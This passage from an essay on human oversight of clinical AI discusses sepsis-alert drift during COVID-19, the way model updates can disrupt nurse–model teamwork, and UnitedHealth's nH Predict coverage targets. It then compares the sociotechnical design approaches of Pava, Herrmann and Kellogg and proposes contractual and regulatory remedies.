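Clinicians learn how far to trust software by seeing when it is right, and that experience becomes less useful if their patients change. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports that daily alerts from Epic's first sepsis model rose by 43% around the arrival of COVID-19, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients because they had postponed planned surgery. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

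Some of the increase was probably justified, since the remaining patients were sicker. But Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that the pandemic also made fever a less reliable sign of bacterial sepsis, because many feverish patients had a virus. The University of Michigan's hospital switched the model off in April 2020.

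Vendors also update the software, and an update that makes it more accurate can make the nurse and the software less accurate as a pair. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this in experiments with volunteers on an invented task. In a hospital, suppose the old model is wrong about 10 out of 100 patients, all of them on dialysis. The nurse has learned this and overrides it each time, so all 100 decisions are right. The new model is right about the dialysis patients but wrong about 6 patients with leukaemia, and the nurse has not learned to override those errors.

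| | Model alone | Nurse and model |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 90 right | 100 right |
| New model, nurse keeps her old habits | 94 right | 84 right |

The nurse now overturns 10 correct answers and accepts 6 wrong ones, yet the vendor could truthfully say that the new model is more accurate. To avoid the harm, the hospital would have to tell her where the new model makes errors, and the vendor would have to know where those errors are.

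A nurse might eventually notice the change, but individual experience accumulates slowly. Suppose the share of true alerts on a ward drops from 40% to 27%, and the ward receives five alerts a week. In ten weeks, about 13 of its 50 alerts would be true. If the rate were still 40%, the chance of 13 or fewer true alerts would be only about 3%, so anyone counting would have good reason to suspect a problem. But if ten residents share the alerts equally, each sees one every two weeks and would need almost two years to see 50, by which time most would have moved to another ward.

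Under guidance that the FDA finalised in December 2024, a company can describe planned updates to an AI device in advance and then make them without a new application for each one. Patients can benefit sooner from a better model, but nurses have to revise their judgement of it more often.

### Limits set by an insurer

A doctor with full authority to recommend treatment may still be unable to provide it if an insurer refuses to pay. In the United States, private insurers manage Medicare benefits for many older people and can refuse to cover more days in a nursing home after a hospital stay. UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers, owned a program called nH Predict that estimated how long a patient would need this care by comparing them with earlier patients.

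Ross and Herman, of the health news site STAT, reported in *UnitedHealth pushed employees to follow an algorithm to cut off Medicare patients' rehab care* (2023) that managers had required the staff who handled these cases to keep patients' stays within 1% of the program's estimates. UnitedHealth said that the program was a guide for planning care and did not make coverage decisions.

A 2024 report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, *Refusal of Recovery*, found that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the insurer was automating parts of its review process. The timing does not prove that software caused the increase, since managers could also have tightened the criteria. Some of the refused care may also have been unnecessary, because nursing homes earn money from longer stays.

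If STAT's account is right, two people lost authority in different ways. The insurer's employee could disagree with the estimate, but a target discouraged her from doing so. The patient's doctor never saw an alert that she could reject. She could recommend 30 days and write a good explanation, but the family would still have to pay for the last part of the stay, appeal, or take the patient home. The hospital's records would not show any of this as an override.

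An appeal can restore the doctor's choice, but it takes time that a patient about to lose her nursing-home place may not have. The hospital cannot redesign the insurer's software or set targets for the insurer's employees.

### Pava's deliberations

Sociotechnical designers had noticed some of these difficulties before hospitals used predictive models. Austrom and Ordowich, in *NA Design of Nonroutine Work Systems*, explain that sociotechnical practice from the 1950s to the 1970s reflected the predominant workplaces of the time. They describe knowledge work as mostly unrepeated and unpredictable, and as starting from imprecise information. A table of who controls each step has limited use when the steps differ from case to case.

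In *Managing New Office Technology* (1983), the American organisational scholar Calvin Pava proposed a different unit of design, the deliberation. Deliberations are the exchanges through which people settle an uncertain issue, whether in a formal meeting, a phone call or a corridor conversation. Designers identify the main issues, the people whose knowledge or interests bear on each, the information those people need, and where they can discuss the issue. Pava called each such group a discretionary coalition, because its members have to make trade-offs that no job description can settle in advance.

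A hospital could treat a sepsis alert as the start of a deliberation about whether the patient needs treatment now. The nurse who has examined the patient and a physician who can order treatment would have to speak within, say, 15 minutes. In a separate monthly deliberation, nurses, residents and the data team would discuss whether the alert threshold still makes sense.

This design copes fairly well with staff changes because it specifies what knowledge has to be present but not who brings it. An agency nurse can take part in her first shift if she has examined the patient and the software shows her whom to call. Someone senior may still overrule her. In Adam Hart's case in Nevada, Pava's method would have included the physician from the start, but it has no rule for what happens if the physician sides with the protocol.

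The method also takes time. Hospitals repeat many tasks thousands of times, and discussing every vaccination would be a waste. The method suits decisions about unusual patients and periodic reviews of the software better than it suits routine alerts.

### Herrmann and the organisation in the loop

In *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI* (2024), Thomas Herrmann argues that people should keep adapting an AI system as they oversee and correct it, provided that they exercise their autonomy together. A team should be able to decide whether an AI output enters the next step of the work, veto it, and interrupt part of an automated process without shutting down the rest.

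Suppose nurses decline a fluid protocol for 30 dialysis patients in a row. Under Herrmann's approach, the hospital would look for what the patients had in common and add an exception for dialysis, so nurses would no longer need to override the protocol for these patients. This is a better use of override data than ranking staff by how often they depart from the protocol, and it preserves an experienced nurse's knowledge after she leaves.

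Herrmann also expects colleagues to help explain the software. A new resident may trust an alert because she trusts a nurse who has used it for years. This is realistic, but the resident may go on trusting the alert after the model has changed, even though the nurse's trust was based on an earlier version.

In an earlier article, *Keeping the organization in the loop* (2023), Herrmann and Sabine Pfeiffer argued that a person can't oversee AI well without an organisation that supports her. They developed the idea from two cases of software that predicts when machines will need maintenance, and described four connected loops:

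- using the AI's output
- adjusting the AI
- carrying out the original task, such as repairing the machine
- responding to changes in the surroundings

On a ward, the third loop would be examining and treating patients, and the fourth would include a new virus, a different mix of patients or a vendor's update. The organisation matters because the hospital can spot a change in time to warn the ten residents who share a ward's alerts only if it pools their results.

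There is little evidence that constant adaptation works in hospitals. Herrmann's 2024 article revises eight rules of thumb that he and his colleagues had checked against 306 problems in 13 cases, some of them from health care but only one involving AI. Constant adaptation also has a drawback, because the next agency nurse has to learn every change to the system.

### How River's staff renegotiated their work

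The evidence from River is more detailed, although its tool used fixed rules and the events took place from 2012 to 2014. Kellogg watched the department for three months before staff began using the reminders and for 18 months afterwards. She shadowed staff more than 400 times, studied all 6 managers and 14 medical assistants, and followed 28 of the 47 doctors closely. She also interviewed staff during breaks and read their working documents.

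The doctors wanted the reminders because they hoped to spend more time on complicated patients. They were determined that the technology should not decide who got a vaccine, so assistants had to get the doctor's approval in a short meeting before each clinic. This protected the doctors' authority but gave the assistants extra checking. The assistants said nothing in team meetings for fear of being labelled "troublemakers". The department had no formal protection for workers who spoke up.

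Managers became interested when some of the best assistants started looking for other jobs. They let the assistants meet alone for the first half of each staff meeting and then present their concerns as a group. The assistants explained that they lost their checking time whenever managers sent them to cover the department's blood laboratory. They proposed that doctors send patients to the hospital's laboratory downstairs when the department's own was short-staffed.

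Doctors agreed to a trial, which soon ran into trouble because the downstairs laboratory could not print labels for River's patients, who had to come up to the department first. Managers got the IT staff to change the records system. They also tracked which doctors were still using the department's laboratory, and team leaders told colleagues when their team was doing worse than others. Doctors, assistants and managers told Kellogg that they benefited from the arrangement, and a manager said that no more assistants had left.

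Kellogg calls this process experimentalist governance. Local teams try a new way of working, a central group compares the results and changes the rules or the technology, and the teams try again. She observed two more rounds:

- In early 2014, permanent assistants were doing the temps' checking, and the rule for a pneumonia vaccine kept producing reminders that they had to verify by hand. Managers agreed to recruit permanent staff and had the IT department rewrite that rule and another one.
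- From April 2014, doctors asked assistants for more and more tasks, each in a different way. The assistants used their meetings to ask for a common standard.

The discussion of the vaccine rule came close to joint optimisation, because managers and doctors were choosing the technology and the doctor's task together, after months of working with both. Managers asked the doctors whether they wanted a complicated rule or a simpler one with information that would let them decide for themselves. One doctor preferred to see the information. Another did not want it on a sheet that patients could read, because he would have to spend time explaining it.

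This study can show how one department reached an agreement, but not how often others would. River had a large grant that paid for some of the managers' and team leaders' time. Its doctors wanted the technology to succeed, and managers needed to keep the assistants. Assistants who were easy to replace would have had less bargaining power. The method also relied on monitoring doctors, so applying it to overrides would have the same drawback as Penda's rankings.

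### What each reply can fix

The three replies deal with change much better when it starts inside the hospital.

| What changes | Deliberations (Pava) | Continuous redesign (Herrmann) | Negotiated cycles (River) | Power needed from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Help newcomers find the right people | Preserves some knowledge as rules | Won a promise of permanent staff | A budget for posts and training |
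| Skills | Can plan practice without AI | Helps if someone measures unaided work | Not tested | Time for practice and testing |
| Software and patients | Bring users and data staff together | Can detect errors across many cases | Worked for rules that local IT staff could edit | The vendor's cooperation |
| An insurer's limits | Can prepare an appeal | Little | Not tested | Contracts, regulators or the law |

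River's managers could have an unhelpful rule rewritten because the records system allowed it. A ward with Epic's sepsis model may be able to adjust the threshold or the message, but it can't change how the model handles leukaemia, so it needs a contract that obliges the vendor to announce changes, supply test results for relevant groups of patients, and let the hospital keep the old version while it tests the new one. A large hospital group could probably insist on these terms. A small rural hospital might have to buy through a group of hospitals or rely on a regulator.

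A meeting on the ward cannot remove a target set by an insurer. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed physician or other qualified professional to make an insurer's decision to refuse care as medically unnecessary. But this reviewer works for the insurer, and a target could influence her as it allegedly influenced UnitedHealth's staff. A more direct remedy would prohibit targets tied to the software's estimate, or keep coverage in place until an independent reviewer has heard from the treating doctor.

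A hospital can usually switch off faulty software without negotiating with the vendor. Michigan's hospital could do this quickly because it had a committee authorised to decide. Nurses on a night shift normally have no such authority, and turning the model off for everyone would also stop the correct alerts. A hospital could instead let the senior nurse and physician on duty suspend a faulty alert on their own ward until morning, provided that they arrange extra checks on patients and tell the data team at once.
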